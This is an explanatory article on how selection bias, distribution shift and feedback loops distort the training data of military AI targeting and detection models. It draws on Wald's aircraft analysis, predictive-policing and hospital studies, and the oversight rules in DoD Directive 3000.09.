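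Even the footage that units keep can be hard to assemble. Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, drone makers and military insiders, who consistently said that the quality of battlefield data varied widely. The data is often scattered across databases and units, so a company that gets one unit's archive may train only on data from one stretch of the front.

### Places no drone watches

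More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air collecting footage, according to the same Euromaidan Press article, but they can't cover every area equally. When a database shows no targets in a valley, the valley may be empty, or nobody may have looked there.

Suppose two valleys each hold 50 vehicles, and drones find 40 in the first but only five in the second because they rarely fly over the second. A model trained on the recorded sightings would rate the first valley as eight times as promising. To correct this, developers need to know where the drones flew and what their cameras could see, including on flights that found nothing.

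The US military has had this problem on a global scale. Project Maven's founders were worried about China, but the project began with footage from the Middle East and Africa because American drones were flying there, Manson told The Wire China. The team also had several years of older footage. Manson describes it as unusable because it didn't fit current systems, but according to Shanahan, Maven's first models trained on archived video, so some of it must have been usable.

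The military later filled part of the gap with data collected outside combat. For the submarine detector, developers added hundreds of thousands of inputs from sources such as port cameras, infrared sensors and buoys. One defence official told Manson that the United States watched the Chinese military constantly to get training data. This produces labels for what an object is without anyone striking it. But a ship seen on a peacetime patrol may look different in a war, when it could be damaged, hidden by smoke or sailing without lights.

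### Abraham Wald and the aircraft that did not return

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by its survivors. The best-known military example concerns Abraham Wald, a mathematician who worked for the US war effort in the 1940s. In the popular story, officers want to armour bombers where the returning planes have the most bullet holes. Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there don't come back.

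Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* finds little evidence for the dramatic details of the story. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and don't recommend where to put armour. However, W. Allen Wallis, a member of Wald's research group, later recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts of the aircraft with the most hits, and that Wald had worked out how to estimate which parts were really vulnerable.

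*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of the wartime work, contains the mathematics. In one example, 400 planes go on a mission and 380 return, 320 of them without a hit. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes, so 80 planes must have been hit.

Let q be the chance of surviving one hit, and assume that earlier hits don't weaken a plane. A plane hit twice then returns with probability q², so the 20 planes that came back with two hits imply that 20/q² planes were hit twice. Adding up all the planes that were hit gives:

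32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q = 0.851, which means that each hit brings down about 15 percent of the planes that receive it.

| Hits | Planes that returned | Estimated planes hit that many times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Total | 60 | 80 |

Wald could estimate how dangerous hits were because he knew how many planes had set out. In data from the returning planes alone, hits would have looked harmless, since all 60 damaged planes had made it home. A drone force also needs to know how many drones it sent out, so it should log every launch as well as every video it gets back.

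Finding a plane's vulnerable parts takes more outside information. Wald imagines that the returning planes have been hit in only one of two areas. Either the enemy never hits the other area or every hit there is fatal, and there is no way to tell which from the returning planes. He proposes working out where hits should land from the spread of the guns' fire, or by firing dummy bullets at a plane.

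In another made-up dataset, Wald assumes that the engine area should receive 24.8 percent of the hits from 20-millimetre cannon. On the returning planes it received only 14 percent. The estimated chance of surviving a cannon hit anywhere is 82.5 percent, so the chance of surviving one on the engine is:

(14 / 24.8) × 82.5% = 46.6%

The most dangerous hit in the example is a cannon hit on the engine, which brings down a plane more than half the time.

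Drone footage can mislead in the same way. If almost none of a unit's video shows enemy jamming vehicles, there may be few nearby, or the vehicles may be cutting the video before the drones get close enough to film them. A map of where drones lost their signal would help an analyst tell which explanation is right.

### Attacks that pilots fly by hand

Combat data on guidance software has a different gap, because pilots decide when to use the software. Andreasen wrote for the Modern War Institute that experienced Ukrainian pilots often fly the final attack by hand because they destroy more targets that way than with the available tracking software. They can adjust the aim point, follow a partly hidden vehicle and notice when the software has locked on to the wrong feature. The software is most useful when the radio link starts to fail.

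If many pilots work like this, the records will judge the software mostly on difficult attacks. The following figures are invented.

| Radio link | Flown by hand | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 hits in 80 attacks (50%) | 9 hits in 20 attacks (45%) |
| Failing | 2 hits in 20 attacks (10%) | 24 hits in 80 attacks (30%) |
| All attacks | 42% | 33% |

Pilots have the higher overall hit rate, although the software hits three times as often when the link is failing and nearly as often when it's good. If both faced a failing link in half their attacks, pilots would hit 30 percent of the time and the software 37.5 percent. A commander who saw only the overall rates might remove the software from the attacks where it helps most.

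Andreasen's account seems to conflict with CSIS's estimate that autonomous navigation raises success rates to 70 or 80 percent. Both could be right if CSIS was describing average crews under jamming and Andreasen was describing the best pilots with a working link. A fair comparison would need results separated by pilot skill and link quality, which neither source gives.

The record should also show who was in control at impact. Suppose the software locks on to a bush, and the pilot takes over and hits the tank. A database that stores only "software on, target hit" would count this as a success for the software, even though it is a useful example of failure. If the drone also recorded the pilot's steering, developers could use attacks flown by hand to train the software to steer as an expert does.

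### What happens to accuracy in new conditions?

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained a model and those in which people use it. A US Air Force test from the early 2020s shows how badly it can affect a target detector. Developers first gave data to an experimental program from a sensor that looked down at a slant for a single surface-to-surface missile. They then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

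*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a targeting program that was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but reported 90 percent confidence, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official. Simpson was more worried by the false confidence than by the low accuracy, and he blamed the training data.

A confidence threshold would not have protected a user. If the figures describe individual alerts, an operator who accepted only those above 80 percent confidence could have seen 100 alerts, of which only 25 were correct. This was one test of one experimental program, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the errors.

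Maven's detectors had similar trouble when they moved between regions.

| Place | Reported performance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | Manson in The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10 to 30% | Manson in The Wire China |

In the Philippines, people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson confirms the fall to 30 percent in the interview, while the starting figure of 70 percent comes from the review. The review uses the term "success rates" and Manson uses "accuracy", and neither explains how the military calculated them. Manson also says the team struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no measurement of how well humans did the same task. The figures are good evidence of a large drop, but not of exactly how many targets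 the detectors missed.

In Ukraine, the detectors had trouble with snow, and they also couldn't distinguish intact tanks from those whose turrets had been blown off, so they were no use for damage assessment. The fighting itself causes this second kind of shift. As a war goes on, more of the tanks in view are wrecks, and a detector trained on intact tanks will keep flagging them.

Retraining raised Maven's scores, but according to the review, the system still made ten false detections per square kilometre long after the military had deployed it in Ukraine. At that rate, it would make 1,000 false detections in an area ten kilometres by ten.

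New images help more when familiar objects look different, as people do against a jungle background, than when the same image starts to mean something else. If an army begins parking inflatable tanks where it used to park real ones, new pictures won't help a detector tell them apart until someone finds out which tanks are inflatable.

How much a drop in accuracy matters also depends on where the system is used. Manson said in an interview with Bateman that military planners expected to tolerate more errors in a war at sea, where civilian ships might have had time to leave, than in a city.

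Developers may not notice a gap in the training data before they field a model, because the test data often has the same gap. For example, a detector that was never trained on snowy scenes could pass every available test if the test data has none either. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, warns that testers often need more data than they can feasibly collect.

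### Giving rare strikes more weight

If an army rarely strikes a certain kind of site, developers can make each of those strikes count for more in training. The standard weight is one divided by the chance that a site of that kind gets struck:

weight = 1 / P(struck | features)

In an invented example, an army strikes half of the sites near roads but only one in 20 of those in forests.

| Place | Sites | Struck | Struck and military | Weight | Estimated military sites |
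|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near roads | 400 | 200 | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| In forests | 400 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 320 |

Of the 220 struck sites, 96 are military, or 44 percent. Weighting the results raises the estimate to 60 percent, or 480 of all 800 sites. The weighted estimate is correct if the struck sites are typical of their kind. But the forest estimate is based on only 20 strikes, and mislabelling one of them would change the overall result by 2.5 percentage points.

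Weighting works only if every kind of site has some chance of being struck and if, among sites with the same recorded features, the choice of which to strike does not depend on whether they are military. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires the same two conditions for its exact estimates.

Hospitals fail the first condition if the army never strikes them, because there are then no strikes to weight. The 500 walled sites fail the second because the analysts used an informant's knowledge. Each of those sites had a one in five chance of being struck, so every strike gets a weight of five. The 90 struck sites that were military then count as 450 out of 500, and the estimate is still 90 percent.

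Differences between analysts can provide some of the missing information. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a case left unlabelled by one person might have been labelled by another. Suppose two teams are each randomly assigned 100 similar sites. The cautious team strikes 10, of which 9 are military, and the bolder team strikes 30, of which 21 are military. If the bolder team would also have struck everything the cautious team chose, its 20 extra strikes include 12 military sites, or 60 percent, compared with 90 percent for the cautious team's strikes. This suggests that the less obvious sites are much less likely to be military.

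The method provides no information about the 70 sites that even the bolder team left alone. It also depends on how much the teams' choices would overlap. D'Amour points out that this overlap is unknown when nobody can see both teams decide the same case. Armies also usually assign teams by sector rather than at random, so the teams' sites may differ from the start.

### How wide are the honest bounds?

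When statisticians can't determine the exact answer, they can calculate the lowest and highest answers that fit the data. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) credits the economist Charles Manski with an early version of this method from 1990, based on the most extreme possible outcomes.

Among the 500 walled sites, anywhere from none to all of the 400 unstruck ones could be military. The military share of all 500 is therefore between 90 and 490 sites, or 18 to 98 percent. This range contains the true 40 percent but is too wide to be of much use to a commander.

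An extra assumption can narrow the range of possible values. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) assumes a limit on how much the odds can differ between cases with known outcomes and similar cases with hidden ones. The odds that a struck site is military are 90 to 10, or nine to one. If the odds for similar unstruck sites can differ from that by at most a factor of two, they lie between 4.5 to one and 18 to one.

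| Largest allowed difference in odds | Overall military share |
|---|---|
| none | 90% |
| factor of 2 | 83 to 94% |
| factor of 24 | 40 to 98% |
| no limit | 18 to 98% |

The factor of two gives a range that doesn't contain the true value. The factor has to be about 24 for the range to include it, because the analysts in this example were very good at picking out military sites. The better the analysts' private information, the less their strikes reveal about other sites. A developer can't determine from the strike records which factor to use, and has to choose it using other knowledge.

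Wald's bounds also depended on an assumption. In another example, he assumed that a plane's chance of surviving each new hit was between 80 and 90 percent of its chance of surviving the previous one. Under that assumption, the chance of surviving a first hit was between 84.4 and 97.4 percent.

### Looking at sites that nobody struck

An army can remove some of the uncertainty by finding out what some of the unstruck sites are, which requires no assumption about the analysts. It could keep a drone over a site for longer, check public records, question informants or wait until its own troops get there.

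Suppose analysts investigate a random sample of 80 of the 400 unstruck walled sites and find that 22, or 27.5 percent, are military. That implies about 110 military sites among the 400. Adding the 90 that the army struck gives the correct total of 200. With a sample this small, the estimate for the unstruck sites could easily be off by nine percentage points, but without a sample, the military share of those sites could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent.

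Choosing which sites to investigate by how much they could change the estimate can reduce uncertainty more than choosing them at random. Mansouri tested this on loans by hiding known repayment outcomes and then revealing some of them. In a typical case, revealing the roughly 16 percent of hidden outcomes that could change the estimate most removed 61 percent of the uncertainty about the largest errors, while revealing the same share at random removed only 16 percent. An army could similarly start with sites where a wrong score would do the most harm, such as large buildings that might be barracks or schools.

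It is harder to check whether a site was military than whether a loan was repaid. A well-hidden command post can look empty even after a week of watching. If investigators recognised only half of the military sites in the random sample, they would find 11 instead of 22 and estimate that about 14 percent of the unstruck sites were military. When they can't tell whether some sites were military, the bounds on that estimate should stay wider.

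### Why an army can't strike at random to learn

The standard remedy for selective labels is to try some of the options the current policy would reject. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) connects the problem to bandit learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learner sees only the outcome of the action it chose. A lender, for example, can approve a few doubtful applications at random to learn who repays, accepting some losses in the process.

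Doing this with the 400 unstruck walled sites would mean attacking places that are probably civilian. If the army struck 40 of them at random, it would expect to hit 11 military sites and 29 others. Striking a site to find out what it is would also violate two rules of the law of war, which require attackers to direct their attacks only at military targets and to do everything feasible to verify what they are attacking.

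It would also be a poor experiment, because a bomb can destroy the evidence of what the building was for.

An army can lawfully randomise some smaller choices. Once people have properly verified a target, a crew might choose at random between two suitable drones or two approach angles, provided neither option puts civilians at greater risk. The results would help train guidance software, but they would not show whether unverified sites are military.

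It could also randomise which analysts see a model's advice and leave every decision to them. D'Amour describes a method that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for bail decisions, which uses such a trial to measure whether advice improves human decisions. In a hypothetical military version, the trial randomly divides 2,000 sites into two equal groups.

| | Struck | Military | Not military |
|---|---|---|---|
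| Analysts alone | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Analysts with AI advice | 120 | 96 | 24 |

Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of military sites, though nobody knows the number. The advice therefore led analysts to find about six more military sites and make about 14 more wrong strikes. An army that saw this pattern emerge would have good reason to stop the trial early. The comparison measures only how the advice affected these analysts' decisions, so it would not show what the model would do if it chose the targets alone.

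## What happens when the cycle repeats?

A retrained model helps decide where drones fly next, and those flights supply the data for the next retraining. An error in the first dataset can therefore shrink, persist or grow from one cycle to the next. Public sources contain no measurements of this in a targeting model, so the evidence comes from arithmetic, mathematical proofs, and software that police forces and hospitals use.

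### Two zones with equal numbers of targets

Suppose a front has two zones, north and south, with equal numbers of targets. Past records list 60 targets in the north and 40 in the south, perhaps because more drones happened to fly over the north. In each cycle, the army sends 100 flights to the zone with more recorded targets and finds 20 targets there. The enemy replaces its losses.

| After cycle | All flights to the zone with more records | Flights shared in proportion to records |
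|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 to 40 (60% north) | 60 to 40 (60% north) |
| 1 | 80 to 40 (67%) | 72 to 48 (60%) |
| 3 | 120 to 40 (75%) | 96 to 64 (60%) |
| 5 | 160 to 40 (80%) | 120 to 80 (60%) |

After five cycles, 80 percent of the recorded targets are in the north. Even a starting lead of 51 to 49 would have grown to 151 to 49. All 100 new records describe real targets, so checking them one by one would reveal no mistake. The mistake is treating the number of records as the number of targets without considering how many flights went to each zone.

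If the army divides its flights in proportion to the records, 60 flights find 12 targets in the north and 40 flights find eight in the south. The new records also split 60 to 40, so the error neither grows nor shrinks.

Suppose the south holds twice as many targets as the north, so that 100 flights there would find 40. An army that sends every flight north will never discover this. With proportional sharing, the south overtakes the north after four cycles and reaches its true share of two thirds after 16. Its share then keeps rising, because each flight to the south produces more records, which lead to more flights there. Eventually almost every flight goes south, although a third of the targets are in the north.

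### Ensign's urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). Predictive policing software uses crime records to choose where to send officers. They represented the crime records of two neighbourhoods as red and black balls in an urn. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

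When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the final share of red balls depends only on the starting balls and on luck. It follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. An urn that starts with 60 red and 40 black balls will usually end up between 50 and 70 percent red. One that starts with six red and four black could easily end up anywhere from 30 to 86 percent red. Similarly, when an army opens a new sector with only a few sightings, early luck can shape its records for a long time.

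When the crime rates differ, the urn eventually fills with one colour. In an example by Ensign and colleagues, an officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to one neighbourhood and 11 percent of visits to the other. In the long run the officer goes only to the second neighbourhood, which has barely more than half the crime.

The long-run result can take a very long time to appear, though. If the two neighbourhoods start with equal records, then by a rough calculation the first one's records must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before the second holds 90 percent of the total, and no war would last that long. Larger differences between the neighbourhoods have this effect much sooner, and an army that always searches the top-ranked zone has the problem from the first cycle. In practice, the rule for assigning flights therefore matters more than the urn's long-run result.

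### Counting finds per flight

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the records. They drop a larger share of the finds from places that officers visit more often. An army using this method with 60 flights north and 40 south would keep 40 percent of the 12 northern finds and 60 percent of the eight southern ones. That leaves an average of 4.8 finds from each zone, which matches the equal numbers of targets.

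An army can get the same information without discarding any data by dividing finds by flights. Twelve finds in 60 flights and eight finds in 40 flights are both a rate of 20 percent. To calculate these rates, the army needs a complete flight log and at least some flights to each zone. If all 100 flights go north, it can't calculate a rate for the south.

The researchers tested their correction with crime data from Oakland, California. One simulation compared two areas that started with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. The first area should have received 56.7 percent of the police, but the urn model sent all of them there until the correction was applied, which brought the share close to the right figure. The correction also worked on the records that go into PredPol, a commercial policing program, although the predictions stayed noisy.

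These simulations assume that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Drones, however, find fewer vehicles under trees than in the open, so the number found per flight would still understate the number of targets in a forested zone.

### Why a stable model can be wrong

The urn model covers a feedback loop in which predictions change which records get collected. Predictions can also change the events themselves. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when acting on it influences the outcome. In one of their examples, a bank charges a risky borrower higher interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

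Let D(θ) be the data that results from using a model with settings θ. Retraining chooses new settings that fit this data best:

θ_next = the settings with the lowest average error on D(θ_now)

A model is at a stable point if retraining it on data it helped produce returns the same settings. The 60 to 40 split with proportional flights is an example. The model predicts that 60 percent of new records will come from the north, and they do, so retraining changes nothing. The model also gets a perfect score when tested on the newest records, even though only half of the targets are in the north.

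A stable model has the lowest error on the data it produces, but a different model could have a lower error on the data that it would produce itself. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. Suppose that the coin would land heads 70 percent of the time if the model predicted 50 percent, and that raising the prediction by ten points raises the chance of heads by two points. The stable prediction is 75 percent, because it makes the coin land heads 75 percent of the time. But predicting 83 percent gives a slightly lower average squared error, because it raises the chance of heads to 77 percent and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

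Retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it reaches a stable point when small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data and the measure of error has a suitable shape. If these conditions fail, the model can keep changing with every cycle.

### Can retraining find the truth anyway?

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers a more hopeful result. It assumes that each outcome has a part the model doesn't influence, called the stable signal, and a part that reflects the model's last prediction. Under one common way of training, the next score for a place is:

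next score = (s + β × current score) / (1 + δ)

Here, s is the stable signal, β is the strength of the model's influence, and δ is a penalty that developers add to hold scores down. Retraining settles if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ.

Suppose the stable signals for two places are 2 and 1, but the first model ranks them in the wrong order, with scores of 1 and 3. With β at 1.5 and no penalty, the scores grow without limit and the ranking stays wrong. With a penalty of 1, the scores settle at 4 and 2, which are double the signals but in the correct order and proportion. With a penalty, developers can therefore recover the ranking even when the model's influence is stronger than the signal.

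Two of the proof's conditions are hard to meet in war. First, every kind of case must keep appearing in the data, and that stops happening as soon as the army stops flying over the south. Second, the model's influence must be equally strong across all cases for retraining to preserve the true proportions. If an alert sways reviewers more at night than by day, retraining can settle on distorted scores.

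The stable signal may be wrong. If reviewers mistake an inflatable tank for a real one whether or not the model flags it, retraining will preserve their mistake.

### Do police simulations show runaway loops?

The most detailed recent test is a simulation of Baltimore by Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. They compared PredPol with two simpler hot-spot maps, one based on the past month of crime records and one on a longer history. They ran each method for 300 simulated days, 20 times over, in eight settings that varied in the number of officers, the types of crime, and whether residents' reports supplemented what officers found.

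PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight settings, but its distribution of officers across neighbourhoods became more unequal in all eight, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the long-history map. PredPol was the most accurate method in four settings on the first day, but the long-history map was the most accurate in six on the last day. A method could therefore have looked best in a short trial and later lost its lead.

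The loop was less regular than in the urn. Changes in real crime sometimes drew officers elsewhere and reduced the inequality for a while. The direction of the bias also depended on which crimes the data covered. When given records of aggravated assault, PredPol shifted its predictions towards mostly Black neighbourhoods, but when given records of all crimes, it usually shifted them towards mostly White ones.

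There is less evidence from real policing. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Los Angeles that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when analysts chose the hot spots and days when an algorithm did. This is evidence against an immediate effect on arrests, but the trial did not measure what happened to police deployments after long use of the algorithm.

This research is most relevant to choosing where drones should look, because an army also records more in places it watches more. It is much less relevant to detectors, which can learn what a tank looks like from images taken anywhere. The Baltimore simulation also left out any effect of patrols on crime, whereas an enemy will probably react to drones.

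### Hospital models that change their own data

When a hospital model predicts that a patient will die, the warning can lead doctors to save the patient. The medical record then shows the patient's warning signs followed by survival, so a retrained model may learn that those signs are less dangerous than they are. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem.

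Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this kind of cycle with the records of 130,000 patients. In one test, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model on each period, and changed some outcomes in the next as if doctors had used the model. They set the model to catch 90 percent of deaths. When only 5 percent of its correct warnings saved a patient, a single retraining cut its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, from 44 to 27 percent.

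The saved patients may not explain the whole drop. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that up to 1 percent of patients whom the model correctly rated as safe would be neglected and die. If about one patient in ten dies, this would change almost as many outcomes as the successful warnings did. In the later published version of the study, specificity fell by 9 to 39 percent after one retraining, according to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

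The findings apply only partly to targeting, although Vaid argues in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that they apply equally outside health care. A detector's label of "tank" stays correct after the tank is destroyed. But suppose a model predicts that vehicles gathering near a bridge will attack, and the army destroys them first. The records will show vehicles gathering and no attack, and a model retrained on those records could learn not to predict an attack the next time vehicles gather.

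The opposite loop is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts a 9 percent chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves artificial lungs for patients with at least a 10 percent chance, so this patient goes without one and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts a survival chance of zero.

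Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a loop of this kind with about 31,000 intensive-care stays. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the doctor trusted it, the simulation recorded that the patient had died. The model's false-alarm rate began at 20 percent and climbed with repeated updates. Its AUC, a score for how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed almost flat, but the line between "will live" and "will die" shifted, so the model wrongly predicted death for more and more survivors.

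Doctors who sometimes overruled the model slowed the increase. The researchers call their study a worst-case analysis because, in its basic version, every false alarm was recorded as a death that had not happened.

Systems that rank people could face a similar loop. If an army recorded unidentified dead men as enemies by default, as the US military did in Operation Haymaker, a model retrained on those records would be trained on its own false alarms as if they were correct.

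Most of this medical evidence comes from simulations, partly because hospitals rarely record which predictions doctors acted on, but the problem already affects real systems. Scottish doctors can see a score called SPARRA that predicts emergency hospital admissions, and may treat patients because of it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* identifies this as a difficulty for updating the score, because the newer data may already reflect how doctors responded to the older version.

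### The enemy moves

In the examples so far, the zones keep the same number of targets, but in war, targets under attack hide, disperse or change their appearance. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "adversarial feedback loop" for cases where people respond strategically to a system's decisions. Russian forces did something like this when they pulled vehicles back from the front. A model trained on earlier strikes would then predict vehicles in places they had left.

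Suppose each zone now holds 160 vehicles, and 100 flights find one in eight of those present. After each cycle, half the vehicles in the searched zone move to the other zone. The army starts with the same records as before, 60 to 40, and keeps flying north.

| Cycle | Vehicles in the north | Vehicles in the south | Found in the north |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 240 | 10 |
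| 3 | 40 | 280 | 5 |

Of the 135 records, 95 now come from the north, or 70 percent. After the third move, only 20 of the 320 vehicles, about 6 percent, are still in the north. Training on the latest cycle alone wouldn't help, since all five of its records come from the north.

If the army had sent ten of the third cycle's flights south, those ten would have found three or four vehicles, and the other 90 would have found four or five. The southern flights would have found seven times as many vehicles per flight, and the army would have known that the enemy had moved.

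Falling numbers are hard to interpret without such flights. The vehicles may have been destroyed, hidden or moved elsewhere, and each explanation calls for a different change to the model.

Decoys can corrupt recent data more than older data. The Kosovo strikes showed that a hit on a decoy can be recorded as a hit on a real vehicle. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes on apparent tanks in each of three cycles. The enemy sees that its decoys work and builds more, so the number of strikes on decoys rises from 10 to 20 to 40. Reviewers catch half of these, and the rest are recorded as strikes on tanks. Decoys then make up 13 percent of the recorded tanks across all three cycles, but 25 percent in the last cycle. A model trained only on the newest strikes would therefore learn from the least reliable labels.

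### How often should an army retrain?

Despite these risks, retraining can improve a model's predictions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017, then tested it on data from the next six years. Its average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Retraining every three months gave 0.892, no better than retraining every six.

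Wars usually change faster than hospital admissions. If developers waited six months to train Zvook, a Ukrainian microphone network, on a new drone's sound, the network would have difficulty recognising that drone in the meantime. The right retraining interval depends on how quickly the enemy changes and how quickly developers can get trustworthy labels.

Adam and colleagues used more than 20 years of patient data to compare a model trained once with one updated every year. The updated model did much better when the labels were correct, but did worse than the other model when its own false alarms became labels.

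Retraining on only the past year of data also made their loop worse and was among the worst methods, while retraining on all the data slowed the rise in false alarms. This is a good reason to keep old images when training a detector, since they still show what a tank looks like. But a record of where a tank was parked can be out of date within hours, so a model that predicts locations should give old records less weight.

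A retrained model can also become both more useful and more biased. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found this when models learned partly from earlier models' outputs, and its experiments included image classification. The stability of the bias depended on whether a model's outputs kept the same proportions as its training data. If 60 percent of blurred vehicles are trucks and 40 percent are tanks, a model that always picks the likelier answer will label every blurred vehicle a truck, and a model trained on those labels would learn to do the same.

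### What lets a loop correct itself

A loop can correct itself if some of the data doesn't depend on the model's predictions. PredPol's mathematics came from models of earthquake aftershocks, where predictions don't affect which events are recorded. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an explanation that there are "seismographs everywhere", so scientists detect an earthquake wherever it happens. Microphones such as Zvook's can supply similar data, provided the army doesn't place them according to the model's predictions.

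In the original two-zone example, suppose independent sensors also report five targets in each zone per cycle. If flights are divided in proportion to each zone's records, the northern share of records falls from 60 percent to 57.5 percent after five cycles and to about 54 percent after 50. If every flight still goes north, the share rises to 74 percent after five cycles. The independent reports alone show an even split from the start, so an army should analyse them separately before adding them to the records from directed flights.

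Independent reports can also have gaps. Semsar and colleagues describe other researchers' simulation of Bogotá, which used crimes reported by victims instead of those found by police. The simulation still predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims reported fewer crimes. Similarly, microphones that work poorly in a windy valley would make the valley look quiet.

Blind labelling can keep the model's own mistakes out of the training data. If nobody has labelled the cases blind, developers can leave out the doubtful ones. Adam and colleagues got their best results by dropping every new patient the model had predicted would die, which came close to removing only the false labels. Doing this with a target detector would also discard most pictures of new enemy vehicles, so someone would have to label some of those pictures independently.

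A fixed test set, which developers never train on or relabel with the model's help, can reveal a loop but not repair it. Adam and colleagues saw the false-alarm rate rise because they measured it on patients whose recorded outcomes the model couldn't change. A developer who looked only at AUC would have missed the problem. But a fixed test set also goes out of date. A set from 2024 can show whether a detector still recognises old tanks, but not whether it recognises this month's decoys, so developers need to add new test sets and keep the old ones.

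The most direct remedy is to reserve some surveillance that the model doesn't direct. Medical researchers have proposed a similar approach, in which doctors don't see risk scores for a randomly chosen "hold-out set" of patients, and developers update the score using only data from those patients. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) points out that these patients lose any benefit the score would have brought.

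The group has to be chosen deliberately. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) explains that patients who had a score but happened to go untreated are not a substitute, because the model rated most of them as low risk. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) give the same warning in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. For the same reason, an army can't rely on footage of places that drones happened to pass over on the way to a high-scoring zone.

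Suppose the army lets the model direct 90 of its 100 flights and tosses a coin to choose the zone for each of the other ten. On average, five random flights go to each zone per cycle. After five cycles, these random flights will have found about five targets in the north and five in the south. With numbers this small, chance could easily produce a split of seven to three, so the army would need many more random flights to measure a modest difference between the zones.

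Sending five flights to the south loses few finds if the zones are similar. If the south held half as many targets as the north, the loss would be about half a find per cycle, out of roughly 20. The harm could be greater when drones are scarce, because an enemy unit that a directed flight would have spotted might attack first.

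## Who checks a retrained model before it is used?

The armed force that will use a retrained model, or the company that built it, usually checks it, and few results become public. American and British policies require tests after an update. Ukraine's public announcements describe checks on the companies that train models, but not on the models.

| | Does an update require a check? | Who does it? | Against what data? | Who outside sees the result? |
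|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | yes, if the model is part of a weapon system | the service that owns the weapon, to standards from the Pentagon's test office | realistic conditions, with no named dataset | Congress gets reports on some systems |
| Britain | yes | the project team and a separate verification team | old and new test cases, and data kept apart from training | no known routine publication |
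| Ukraine | not in public announcements | companies validate their own models | combat data on government platforms | no known routine publication |

### Which systems does Directive 3000.09 cover?

The U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It sorts weapons by whether an operator selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further help from an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected.

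Semi-autonomous weapons can contain a lot of AI. The definition allows software to find and identify possible targets, show them to an operator, rank the ones already selected, or steer a munition through its last seconds, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. A drone that locks on to a tank its pilot has chosen is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that searches an area and picks a tank itself is autonomous.

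The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapon systems. The definition of "weapon system" is in a separate Pentagon dictionary, and it is unclear whether the directive covers the Maven Smart System. A detector on an armed drone is clearly covered, but the same detector might not be if it runs in a data centre and puts points on a map.

### When does an update need new approval?

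Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, enough that the original approval no longer covers it. The directive gives no number or test for "substantially".

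Weapons that operate only semi-autonomously do not need this senior review, and neither do some defensive systems that shoot at incoming objects under an operator's supervision. Developers could therefore retrain a detector every week and greatly change its behaviour without any senior official approving the new version, as long as an operator still selected each target.

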